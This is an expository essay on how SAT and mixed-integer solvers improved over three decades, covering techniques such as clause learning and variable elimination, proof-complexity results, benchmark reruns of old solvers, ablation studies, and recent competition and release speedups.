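
In 2005 SatELite brought an effective form of presolve to SAT, in which the solver eliminates variables. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, call it the "most important and most effective" preprocessing available. Their example, with some letters changed, has five clauses that contain x:

(not x or e), (not x or f), (not x or g), (x or not e or not f), (x or h)

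Resolving each of the first three with each of the last two gives six clauses without x. Two of them contain both a variable and its negation, so they always hold and the solver can drop them. That leaves

(g or not e or not f), (e or h), (f or h), (g or h)

These four clauses replace the original five, and the formula has one variable fewer. Once the solver has values for the other variables, it can choose a value for x that satisfies the original clauses. It eliminates a variable only if the number of clauses does not grow. Without this limit, a variable that appears 100 times with "not" and 100 times without could turn 200 clauses into 10,000.

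The reverse step, adding a variable, can also help. If each of 100 literals appears in a two-literal clause with each of 100 others, a new variable can replace those 10,000 clauses with 200. A version of CaDiCaL with an improved form of this step won the 2023 SAT competition.

PrecoSAT (2009) was the first competition winner to keep simplifying the formula during the search. One such step is probing, which works as it does in mixed-integer presolve. Another, called vivification, shortens clauses. For the clause (a or b or c or d), the solver assumes a is false, then also assumes b is false. If unit propagation already leads to a conflict, a or b must be true, so (a or b) can replace the longer clause. These steps take time, and developers find it hard to decide when to run them and for how long.

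| Technique | Early or influential solver | Does it shrink the search? | Does it make steps cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause learning and backjumping | GRASP, 1996 | Yes | No, new clauses add work |
| Watched literals | Chaff, 2001 | No | Yes |
| Activity-based guesses (VSIDS) | Chaff, 2001 | Yes | Yes, scores are cheap to update |
| Clause minimisation | MiniSat, by 2005 | Yes | Yes |
| Variable elimination | SatELite, 2005 | Usually | Usually |
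| Phase saving and rapid restarts | RSat, 2007 | Yes | No |
| Simplification during search | PrecoSAT, 2009 | Yes | Often, but it takes time itself |
| Clause quality scores | Glucose, 2011 | Indirectly, by keeping useful clauses | Yes |
| Local search and target phases | CaDiCaL, 2019; Kissat, 2020 | Yes, mainly when a solution exists | No |

### When better guesses are not enough

In the first example, clause learning only made up for a bad guessing order. Plain backtracking would have done just as well if it had guessed b right after a, because it would have met two conflicts and then changed a. But results about proof length show that for some formulas, plain backtracking can't match clause learning in any order.

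When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, its run contains a proof by resolution. Plain backtracking can produce only tree-like proofs, in which each derived clause is used once and has to be derived again for every further use. With clause learning, the solver can reuse derived clauses. Suppose a proof has 30 intermediate results, and each after the first uses the previous one twice. A solver that reuses results makes 30 derivations, while one that doesn't has to derive the first result alone 2^29 times, which is more than 500 million.

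For some formulas, no tree-like proof can avoid the repetition. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, constructed formulas of size n that have general resolution proofs of length proportional to n, but whose tree-like proofs all have length that grows at least like e^(cn/log n), for some constant c > 0. They also showed that the gap can't be much larger than this.

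A solver that needs T conflicts to refute a formula with n variables yields a general resolution proof of at most n × T steps, so clause learning can never do much better than the shortest such proof. Conversely, *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts* (Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche, 2009) proved that, with restarts and ideal guesses, a solver that learns clauses of the kind described above can match any resolution proof with only a polynomial amount of extra work.

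*Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, 2014) replaces the assumption of ideal guesses with random ones. If a formula with n variables has a resolution proof in which no clause has more than k literals, a solver that guesses at random, restarts often and keeps every learned clause will probably refute the formula within a number of conflicts that grows no faster than n^(2k+2). This bound is polynomial for any fixed k, but n^(2k+2) is already a trillion for 100 variables and k = 2, so the bound doesn't explain why solvers are fast in practice.

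Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, proved that clause learning can give an exponential gain even when the solver makes no random choices. Their formulas state that n objects have an order in which none comes first, which is impossible. Plain backtracking needs exponentially many steps however well it guesses. A solver with clause learning and a fixed version of VSIDS needs exactly n(n − 1)/2 − 3 conflicts when n is at least 6, which is 432 for 30 objects. The value of δ can determine whether a solver gets this gain. The proof requires δ to be at most 0.5, while MiniSat uses 0.95. In earlier experiments, Glucose solved these formulas in polynomial time with δ at 0.6 but not at 0.95.

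### Why clause learning has no single speedup factor

In the first example, clause learning reduces the number of conflicts by a factor of 2^k, which is about 1,000 for k = 10 and a million for k = 20. There is no reduction if the solver guesses b immediately after a. An average over such formulas would depend mostly on which values of k the test set contained and how soon the time limit stopped the slower solver.

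The gain therefore depends on scale, as do some gains in language-model training, and on some formulas clause learning brings no gain. When Beame and colleagues wrote, the best solvers for random formulas didn't use it, while formulas from real applications seemed to require it. Samar and colleagues point out that plain backtracking with ideal guesses solves some formulas efficiently where clause learning with VSIDS-like guesses does not. The factor measured by removing clause learning from a solver therefore holds only for the formulas and time limit used in the test.

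### The limits of the theorems

A short proof helps only if the solver finds it. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that no deterministic method can always find resolution proofs of nearly the shortest length in polynomial time, unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Vinyals (2020), in *Hard Examples for Common Variable Decision Heuristics*, showed without assuming P ≠ NP that solvers using several common rules for choosing the next variable to guess can take exponential time on formulas that are trivial with a fixed order of guesses. The formulas combine an easy contradiction with a very hard one, and extra clauses cause conflicts that raise the scores of the variables in the hard part, so the solver works there instead of on the easy part.

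Beame and colleagues showed how much the order of guesses can matter. They gave a version of Chaff an order derived from the structure of the original problem, before its translation into clauses. This made the solver, which already used clause learning, exponentially faster on formulas about tasks that depend on one another.

The match with general resolution also assumes that the solver restarts and never deletes a clause, whereas real solvers delete many. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) calls it an open question whether clause learning without restarts is still as powerful as general resolution.

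The theorems about proof length also don't explain a solver's speed on formulas that have a solution. For these formulas the solution itself is the proof, and it is always short, so the difficulty is in finding it. Phase saving and local search help solvers find it.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, so clause learning alone can't prove this efficiently either. But modern solvers also use steps that go beyond resolution, such as adding new variables, so this lower bound doesn't apply to everything they do.

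## How much did SAT solvers improve, and which techniques caused it?

BerkMin, one of the strongest SAT solvers of 2003, solves 77 of the 400 problems from the 2022 SAT competition with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The 2021 winner solves 284 on the same machine. In the main ablation study, from 2011, clause learning made by far the largest difference. But even the people who build the best solvers only partly understand how much each later technique contributes.

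### Three decades of solvers on one machine

For the SAT Museum, Biere and colleagues ran the competition winners from 2002 to 2022 whose code they could obtain. They also ran GRASP and Boehm1, a backtracking solver without clause learning that won the first competition in 1992. Each solver had up to 5,000 seconds per problem on the same 2016 hardware. The problems came from six competitions: 100 from 2002, 300 from 2011, and 400 each from 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Newer solvers generally solved more problems in every set. Most years brought only a small gain, with a jump every three to five years.

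In a talk in 2024, Biere and colleagues gave exact counts and added problems from 2004 and 2023, as well as the 5,355 problems of the competition's anniversary track:

| Solver | 2004 set (324) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | 9 | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| GRASP, 1997 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff, 2001 | – | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin, 2003 | – | 77 | 62 | 2,142 |
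| MiniSat, 2005 | 163 | 135 | 110 | – |
| SatELite with MiniSat, 2005 | 165 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 210 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 246 | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 239 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT family, 2016 | 247 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| MapleSAT family, 2019 | 255 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 255 | 266 | 256 | 3,784 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 264 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
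| Kissat, 2021 winner | 264 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| CaDiCaL, 2023 winner | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

These counts can't be converted into speedups, because most runs of the older solvers on the newer sets hit the time limit. Some runs also failed for reasons other than slow search. On the 2022 problems, the 2004 version of zChaff ended 85 runs with neither an answer nor a timeout. Several old solvers had built-in limits on clause length and silently cut off longer clauses. The team fixed many such faults, and its patches total 9,758 lines.

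GRASP used clause learning but solved fewer problems than Boehm1 on all four sets. The large improvement came with Chaff, which added watched literals and VSIDS. Crediting each solver's new techniques with its gain over the previous solver would therefore attribute almost all of the improvement to watched literals and VSIDS and none to clause learning, even though VSIDS computes its scores from learned clauses.

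### Where the jumps came from

Biere and colleagues date the first jump to around 2006 and link it to preprocessing, which SatELite had made effective a year earlier. Their later counts suggest that other changes mattered more. Without a preprocessor, MiniSat 2005 solved 135 problems from the 2022 set, 58 more than BerkMin. With SatELite added, it solved only 13 more on that set, two more on the 2004 set and no more on the 2023 set. So most of the improvement over BerkMin came from MiniSat itself, which shortened learned clauses, refined the VSIDS scores and had faster code. The combined entry may have used a different version of MiniSat, so the comparison is slightly uncertain. Preprocessing may also have become more valuable once developers built it into the solver, as they did in MiniSat 2008. That version solved 190 problems from the 2022 set, but its gain includes three years of other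 changes.

The second jump is harder to date because it appears in 2016 on the older sets and in 2019 on the problems from 2021 and 2022, with a smaller rise in 2020. Biere and colleagues attribute it to a combination of local search, more aggressive variable elimination, and rephasing, in which the solver periodically resets its variables' saved values.

The counts partly support this explanation. Local search should help mainly on formulas that have a solution, since it can't prove that none exists. Kissat 2020 solved 183 more of the anniversary problems than the 2019 winner, and 153 of those had a solution. On the 2023 set, it solved 22 more formulas with a solution and 5 fewer without one. Target phases, which also help find solutions, would produce the same pattern, so the counts can't separate the effects of the two techniques.

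The MapleSAT family comes closer than CPLEX's releases did to a history of single changes. Its solvers won four years in a row, and each year a different team added something to the previous winner:

| Winner | Main addition | 2004 set | 2022 set | 2023 set | Anniversary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Starting point | 247 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| 2017 | Vivification of learned clauses | +3 | 0 | +12 | +66 |
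| 2018 | Chronological backtracking | −2 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| 2019 | Filter for duplicate clauses, regular switching between guessing rules | +7 | +8 | +14 | +63 |

Chronological backtracking made almost no difference on these problems, although the solver that introduced it to the family won that year's competition. With this technique, the solver sometimes undoes only its latest guess where it would normally jump back further. Together, the three years of additions raised the number of problems solved by 3% to 4% on three of the sets and by 12% on the 2023 problems. Differences of a few problems may be due to luck.

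The value of a solver's features depends heavily on the problems it is given. For example, Kissat has fewer simplification routines than CaDiCaL but runs them more aggressively. The 2020 version of Kissat solved 10 more of the 2022 problems than the 2019 version of CaDiCaL, but 36 fewer of the 2023 problems.

Biere and colleagues do not divide the overall progress among techniques. In the museum paper, they leave that to later work and ask whether all the techniques in modern solvers are useful. In the 2024 talk, the team still reported only a "partial understanding of the impact of solver features" and announced a project to reassess those features.

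### Has progress stalled?

Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who built GRASP, have argued that SAT solving has seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. Marques-Silva made the argument in a 2019 talk and Sakallah at a 2023 seminar. Biere and colleagues present the SAT Museum as evidence against this view.

On competition problems, solvers clearly kept improving. Tuning on past problems can't explain all of the improvement, because at least three quarters of the problems in recent competitions were new. Solvers from 2021 and earlier could not have been tuned on the new problems of 2022, yet the number solved on that set still rose from 77 for BerkMin to 284. Newer solvers also did better on the problems from 2011 and 2004. On the 2004 problems, zChaff's version of that year solved 113 and Kissat solved 264. These results are evidence against a suggestion by Laurent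 Simon, a founder of the modern competitions, that recent competitions might select problems that favour recent solvers. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the result, since all of them compete in or help organise the competition.

The claim of stagnation has more support outside competitions. Many applications call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly changed formulas, which is called incremental solving. One example is MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. In 2021, Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 as the solvers called in MaxSAT. According to the museum paper, they found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems. A possible reason is that many of the calls are too short for time-consuming simplification to help much. Kissat does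 not support incremental solving at all (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*).

In contrast, a 2023 study by Biere, Froleyks and Wang found that CaDiCaL was far better than MiniSat at finding a formula's backbone, the variables that have the same value in every solution. This task also takes many related calls to the solver. In 2020, Bruno Dutertre had also found improvements over MiniSat, on formulas that come from reasoning about computer arithmetic, but his ranking of solvers differed from the competition's, with the competition's second-best solver coming seventh.

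The museum data rule out general stagnation since 2003, but they don't show that every user benefited. For some MaxSAT users, the gains over MiniSat may have been close to zero.

### New solvers on an old machine

The Time Leap Challenge asked whether better solvers or better computers contributed more. Fichte and colleagues ran three new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 and three old ones on a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. For comparison, the team also ran the new solvers on the new machine and the old ones on the old machine. The first version of the study appeared in 2020 and a corrected one in February 2021:

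| Solver | 2020: old machine | 2020: new machine | 2021: old machine | 2021: new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1996 | 73 | 76 | dropped | dropped |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 | dropped | dropped |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat, 2003 | – | – | 38 | 71 |
| Forklift, 2003 | – | – | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSAT family, 2019 | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |

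In the first version, the new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new machine.

Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus" because it counted wrong answers as solved problems. For example, zChaff declared one formula satisfiable within 0.1 seconds and without a single guess, although nearly every other solver found it unsatisfiable. GRASP made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues found nine contradictory results among the old solvers on the new machine, not counting problems that only zChaff claimed to have solved. They argued that correcting these errors would make the new solvers look much better. They also objected that the set of problems was small and uncommon. GRASP's result looks odd in hindsight, since a much better computer added only three problems to its count, while siege's count more than doubled.

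In the corrected version, Fichte and colleagues checked the solvers' answers and thanked Biere for his comments. They dropped GRASP because a fault in how it read formulas made it unpredictable, and zChaff because it gave nine wrong answers. Their replacements, Forklift and Jerusat, did better, so the correction did not favour the new solvers. The averages are now 92 for new solvers on the old machine and 91 for old solvers on the new one. When each team is measured by its virtual best solver, the old solvers lead 134 to 124. The museum paper came out two years later but discusses only the 2020 version and mentions the correction only as promised.

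The corrected paper finds that neither algorithms nor hardware clearly contributed more, so it doesn't support the conclusion in the 2023 survey by Fichte and colleagues that algorithmic progress "dominates". The survey cites the uncorrected 2020 version.

Forklift on the new machine and Glucose on the old one both solved 105 problems, so thirteen years of work on solvers helped about as much on this set as twenty years of hardware improvements. In the test of linear programs described earlier, a similar pair of machines differed in speed by a factor of about 20. The software gain here may be similar, although SAT solvers depend more on memory and the comparison is rough.

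Better software and better hardware also reinforced each other. Old solvers on the old machine solved 41 problems on average. New solvers alone raised this by 51, the new machine alone by 49, and both together by 145. If we average over the two orders in which the upgrades could be made, as the Shapley value does, software accounts for 73 of the additional problems and hardware for 72. Some of the interaction probably comes from newer solvers being tuned to modern processors. MapleSAT solved about as many problems as Glucose on the new machine but 33 fewer on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSAT's design relies on large, fast memory caches.

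The corrected study also includes several solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style for a textbook. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 problems on each machine, while his solver with clause learning solved 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Clause learning and the techniques that usually accompany it thus multiplied the number of problems solved by 5 on the old machine and by 16 on the new one, so the study directly measured a gain that grew with computing speed. Adding Knuth's preprocessor to the clause-learning solver raised its total by 6 on the old machine and 13 on the new one.

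### Switching techniques off

The most complete ablation is by two of the people who see stagnation. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, modified MiniSat 2.2.0 so that they could switch off each of its four main techniques. They collected 1,000 problems from 12 areas of application and shuffled the variables and clauses of each in ten ways to average out luck. Each version of the solver therefore made 10,000 runs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table gives the number of runs that ended with an answer:

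| Problems | Runs | All techniques on | No clause learning | Older guessing rule instead of VSIDS | No watched literals | No restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 10,000 | 9,068 | 4,837 | 6,932 | 8,409 | 8,653 |
| Circuit testing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 965 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hardware model checking | 2,500 | 2,333 | 762 | 1,872 | 2,241 | 2,307 |
| Software verification | 1,200 | 1,006 | 336 | 592 | 937 | 754 |
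| Cryptanalysis | 300 | 237 | 52 | 22 | 113 | 235 |
| Term rewriting | 500 | 420 | 116 | 248 | 346 | 446 |

Clause learning helped most overall, followed by VSIDS (a rule for choosing which variable to guess next), watched literals and restarts. But the order varied by area. In cryptanalysis, VSIDS mattered more than clause learning. In software verification, restarts added 252 solved runs and watched literals only 69, while on term rewriting MiniSat did better without restarts.

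As with mixed-integer solvers, the size of each technique's effect depends on the mix of problems. Katebi and colleagues included easy problems so that every version of the solver could finish some. Removing clause learning reduced the number of solved runs by two thirds in hardware model checking, but by only 3.5% in circuit testing, which seems to consist mostly of easy problems.

The design may also exaggerate the effect of clause learning. The solver without clause learning still analysed every conflict, because VSIDS needs the result, but then threw the learned clause away, so it did much of the work of learning for only part of the benefit. It also lost backjumping. If restarts stayed on, as the one-at-a-time design suggests, it repeatedly abandoned its search and had no learned clauses to preserve what it had found. A solver designed to work without clause learning might have done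 better.

The measured benefit of VSIDS depends on what it is compared with. Katebi and colleagues found that it solved 2,136 more runs than an older rule from GRASP's time, which favours the literal that appears in the most clauses still unsatisfied. Choosing variables at random solved 7,325 runs, compared with the older rule's 6,932, so VSIDS beat random choice by only 1,743 runs. The older rule does poorly partly because it has to update its counts every time the solver sets or undoes a value.

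Without restarts, MiniSat solved 303 fewer runs on formulas that have a solution and 112 fewer on formulas that don't.

Later refinements had much smaller effects. Switching off phase saving reduced the number of solved runs by 150, from 9,068. Leaving learned clauses at full length reduced it by 71, and changing the restart schedule reduced it by 175. Katebi and colleagues call the impact of such options modest at best. The museum counts are consistent with this for RSat, the 2007 winner, which relied on phase saving and rapid restarts. RSat solved 141 of the problems from 2022, fewer than the 148 solved by the 2005 winner, though it did slightly better than that solver on the 2004 set. Both techniques may still help more when combined with features added to solvers later.

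MiniSat 2.2.0 had no local search, target phases or simplification during the search, so the study couldn't measure their effects. The study also switched off only one of the four main techniques at a time, so it doesn't show how much their effects overlap.

### Competitions since 2023

A victory can depend heavily on the year's problems. On the museum's machines, the 2023 winner, the version of CaDiCaL that adds new variables to the formula, solved 53 more of the 2023 problems than the 2022 winner, but 9 fewer of the 2022 problems. Competitors submit problems of their own, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted hard combinatorial ones that suited their new techniques. The competition limited this effect in 2024 by using at most 20 problems from any participant (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024, *SAT Competition 2024*).

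In 2024, a new version of Kissat won all three categories of the main track, which is for solvers that run on a single core. In the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, its developers describe the runners-up as "far behind". In a talk a few months earlier, they reported that a new version of Kissat had solved 301 problems from the 2022 competition, 17 more than the best earlier winner on that set, and 290 from the 2023 competition, 5 more than the best earlier winner on that one. The 2023 winner had not improved on both sets.

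In 2025 the Freiburg team again entered essentially the same Kissat and focused on adding Kissat's features to CaDiCaL. MallobSat, running on 64 threads, won the track for parallel solvers. It came first on formulas without a solution and second on those with one, as its developers report in SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

SAT Competition rules now prevent the kind of error that spoiled the first Time Leap Challenge. A solver that finds a formula unsatisfiable has to supply a proof, and the problem counts as unsolved if the proof checker can't finish in time (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025).

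The results for 2026, from SAtRes (2026), cover three amounts of computing power:

| Track | Winner | Time limit | Solved | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 s | 276 | – |
| 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 s | 300 | 282 |
| 800 cores | mallob-quick | 200 s | 301 | No other qualified entrant |

The one-core winner combines Kissat with satsuma, a program that exploits symmetries in the formula. In the 32-core track, the winner solved 18 more problems than the runner-up, a margin of about 6%. The score defined on the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page adds up running times and counts each unsolved problem as twice the time limit, so speed also affects the ranking.

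Additional computing power led to few additional solved problems. The limits allow 5,000 core-seconds per problem in the first track, 32,000 in the second and 160,000 in the third. If all three used the same problems, the fivefold increase from the second track to the third added only one solved problem, though users got answers within 200 seconds instead of 1,000.

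## Was solver progress many small gains or a few large ones?

Whether solver progress came in many small gains or a few large ones depends on what counts as one gain. If each release counts as one, progress came in a few large jumps. Of CPLEX's eleven upgrades between 1991 and 2007, three supplied about half of the measured mixed-integer speedup, and the 1998 upgrade alone supplied more than a fifth. But the 1998 release combined dozens of methods, one of them nearly forty years old, and most single changes that developers make today speed up a solver by a few per cent or not at all.

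### Shares of a speedup

Speedups multiply, so the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms. If separate gains g₁, g₂, …, gₙ multiply to a total of G, the share of gain i is

log gᵢ / log G

On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold jump accounts for 22% of Bixby's total speedup of 29,530 times, because the base-10 logarithms are 1 and 4.47. Thirty gains of 20% multiply to a speedup of about 237 times, which is 53% of the total on the same scale. Many small improvements can therefore contribute more than the largest jump on record.

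### The record by release

Bixby gives exact figures for only a few of the CPLEX releases. The average for the others follows from the total.

| Release | Speedup over the previous release | Share of the CPLEX total |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 2.1 | 3.1 | 11% |
| CPLEX 3.0 (1994) | Nearly 5.5 | 17% |
| CPLEX 6.0 | Little or none | About 0% |
| CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | Over 10 | 22% |
| Seven other releases up to CPLEX 11.0 (2007) | About 2.1 each on average | About 7% each |

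On the chart in the 2015 slides, Bixby labels the 1994 peak "Mature Dual Simplex" and the 1998 peak "Mined Theoretical Backlog".

Bixby's treatment of unsolved models probably makes the early figures too high, but correcting for this doesn't remove the 1998 jump. If one of the two versions solved half of the models, the tenfold gain falls to 3.2-fold over the whole test set. The total also falls, to about Lodi's 67.9, so the 1998 release's share rises slightly, to 27%.

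Gurobi's early releases were more even. Bixby's slides give these speedups:

| Gurobi release | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup over the previous release | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The largest of the six supplies 23% of their combined effect, compared with 17% if all six were equal. The decline in unsolved models was similarly spread out. Among models that at least one version could solve within 10,000 seconds, Gurobi (2021) found that version 1.1 failed on 1,259 and version 9.5 failed on 122. The biggest improvement, from version 6.0 to 7.0, accounts for a quarter of the decline.

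Gurobi's later published gains are smaller. Version 10.0 was 13% faster than version 9.5 on mixed-integer linear models, and 24% faster on those that took more than 100 seconds. For version 13.0, Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports gains of 8.2% overall and 15.9% on hard models. Gurobi's *What's New* reports a larger average gain of 26% for version 14.0, from November 2026. Ten releases in a row with gains of 26% would make the solver about ten times faster. Gurobi measured all the published gains itself, on its private library of models.

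Gurobi also publishes a direct comparison with version 1.1, which counts a timeout as ten times the time limit. Version 10.0 was more than 75 times as fast and version 13.0 was 92 times as fast, a gain of about 7% per release between them. Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* gives 84 without naming the version. These totals can't be combined with Bixby's 38.6-fold speedup for the releases up to 6.5, because Bixby multiplied the gains of successive releases. The slowdown from doublings to gains of 8% to 26% is probably real, though changes in the test models may exaggerate it.

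### What a release contains

A steady series of releases could still contain large ideas. A company that ships once a year combines whatever its developers have finished, so the same 26% could come from either one large idea or twenty small ones. Gurobi's incomplete list of changes in version 14.0, for example, includes a parallel version of dual simplex and two changes to the search for good solutions. A large idea can also take several releases to reach its full effect.

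Nor does a large jump prove that there was a large idea. Bixby's slides list what distinguished the solvers of 1998 and after from the older ones, under six headings: linear programming, the choice of variables and cases, primal heuristics, presolve, node presolve (bound tightening during the search), and cutting planes. The last heading covers nine kinds of cut, and the solvers tried twelve heuristics at the start of the search. Suppose everything on the list arrived in CPLEX 6.5 and contributed equally to the tenfold gain:

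| What counts as one innovation | Number | Average speedup of each |
|---|---|---|
| The whole release | 1 | 10 |
| Each heading | 6 | 1.47 |
| Each kind of cut, and each other heading | 14 | 1.18 |
| Each kind of cut, each heuristic, and each other heading | 25 | 1.10 |

The contributions were certainly not equal, and some of the methods arrived in other releases. But even the finest count is too coarse, because it treats presolve as one innovation, while Bixby describes it as "numerous small ideas". The same tenfold jump can be counted as one breakthrough or as 25 successive gains of 10%.

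The 1994 peak, labeled dual simplex, also came from more than one idea. The dual simplex method dates from 1954, but Bixby lists several advances from around 1990 that made it a strong general method, including better rules for choosing each step and much faster linear algebra for large models. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method, which moves through the interior of the allowed region, led to the barrier methods in today's solvers. Bixby also credits it with reviving interest in the simplex method, at a time when many people thought that linear programming codes were close to their final form. Part of the effect of Karmarkar's idea is therefore recorded as progress in a rival algorithm.

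### What one change achieves now

SCIP's developers publish test results for individual features, including features that didn't help. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (Bolusani, Besançon and colleagues, 2024) describes one that did, better handling of symmetry. If a factory has five identical machines, any schedule has up to 120 equivalent versions that differ only in which machine does which set of jobs, and a solver that doesn't recognise this may search many of them. SCIP could already remove such copies when the variables were yes/no choices, and the new version extended its main methods to other variables. Adding this extension improved SCIP's performance by 5.9% on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark and by 25.4% on instances that took at least 1,000 seconds.

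Other features in the same release did less. Researchers had shown that a new way of generating Gomory cuts improved the bound in a single case, but it was ineffective over a whole search. SCIP's developers reworked it until it sped up hard instances. It still slowed down many easy ones, so they left it switched off. A new rule for selecting cuts showed no general improvement in preliminary tests.

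The whole release was only about 1% faster than SCIP 8.0, and 6% faster on instances that took at least 1,000 seconds. That is less than the symmetry feature achieved alone. One reason is that the release also included many bug fixes, which slowed it down. Such fixes can slow a solver by as much as a good new technique speeds it up. Bug fixes also made version 9.2.4 about 2% slower than 9.0, so Hojny and colleagues measured version 10.0 as 4% faster than 9.2.4 but only 2% faster than 9.0.

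SCIP 10.0 also has a new kind of cut for models in which one yes/no variable is the product of several others. These "flower" cuts affected 14 of 698 test runs. They reduced the average time by 15% on those 14 runs and by 0.3% on the whole set.

The value of an idea also depends on the solver around it. Some variables that are allowed to be fractional are guaranteed to have whole-number values in at least one best solution, and a solver that detects them can make stronger cuts and better splits. Hojny and colleagues cite a test in which this detection reduced Gurobi's solving time by 13% on models that took more than ten seconds. SCIP already had a simple form of detection, and version 10.0 added a stronger one that raised the average share of variables identified from 3.3% to 18.8%. Even after the developers retuned many of SCIP's settings to suit it, the effect on speed was roughly neutral,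 so the new detection is off by default. The two tests aren't equivalent, since Gurobi's measured the whole technique while SCIP's measured an extension of an existing one.

### Small on average, large for some problems

Koch and colleagues observe that each new algorithmic idea affects an "increasingly smaller subset of instances", though new releases still bring significant improvements. They also say that a hard problem typically first becomes solvable almost always because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and hardware then steadily reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, and any further gain comes mostly from hardware.

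Progress on a single problem may come in one or two large jumps, even if the average over many problems rises smoothly. Suppose developers have 100 ideas, each of which makes 2% of problems a thousand times faster to solve and doesn't affect the rest. Each idea raises the geometric mean speed by only about 15%, so the average shows a hundred equal small gains. But if the ideas are spread evenly, each problem benefits from exactly two of them, and its solving speed rises a millionfold in two jumps.

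Real speedups are uneven in this way. Across the individual instances that Koch and colleagues selected, software gains over two decades ranged from less than 2-fold to more than 2,000-fold, after dividing out a hardware speedup of about 20-fold.

A technique that improves a solver by 0.3% on average may be decisive for a few users even if it is useless to most. A solver that improves through such techniques needs many of them, and each takes work to build, test and maintain. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10* (Besançon, Bolusani and colleagues, 2025) includes a map of SCIP's components, which shows about 60 primal heuristics, 20 cut generators, 18 presolve routines and 15 rules for choosing a split. One of the presolve routines is a link to the PaPILO library, which now has 18 presolve routines of its own.

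### A few families or many methods?

The best evidence for a few large gains comes from ablations. Disabling cutting planes slowed the 2002 version of CPLEX by a factor of 54, and disabling presolve slowed it by a factor of 11. The other components tested had far smaller effects. If cutting planes count as one innovation, these results imply that progress was concentrated.

But a family includes more than one discovery, and in the CPLEX ablation no single kind of cut gave a speedup of more than 2.5 times when the others were present. SCIP 10.0 offers a newer test of how much a collection of secondary methods adds. Its exact mode, which avoids rounding errors, doesn't yet support many of the solver's features, so Hojny and colleagues also ran the ordinary solver with those features switched off to make the comparison fair. This reduced version still had presolve, Gomory cuts, a good branching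 rule and heuristics, but no other kinds of cut and no symmetry handling.

| Version of SCIP 10.0, without exact arithmetic | Runs solved within two hours | Average time on 350 runs that at least one version solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced set of features | 235 | 1,059 s |
| All default features | 342 | 255 s |

The additional features made SCIP about four times faster and let it solve 107 more runs. The true speedup is probably larger, because the reduced version reached the time limit on many runs. On 153 easier runs, which the exact mode also solved, the features made SCIP only 1.9 times faster. Not all of them were minor, since they include mixed-integer rounding cuts, which were among the more valuable kinds in 2002. Still, a solver that kept only the best-known method from each main family would perform much worse than the current one.

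### Ideas that waited

A third possibility is that the largest jump came from old ideas that became useful only after the rest of the solver improved. According to Bixby, while commercial solvers kept their mixed-integer methods from the 1970s, they became faster only because machines and linear programming algorithms improved. Meanwhile, theory kept advancing. Huang and colleagues trace clique cuts to 1982, flow cover and flow path cuts to 1985, and implied bound cuts to 1991. Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the most valuable kind in the CPLEX ablation, were even older.

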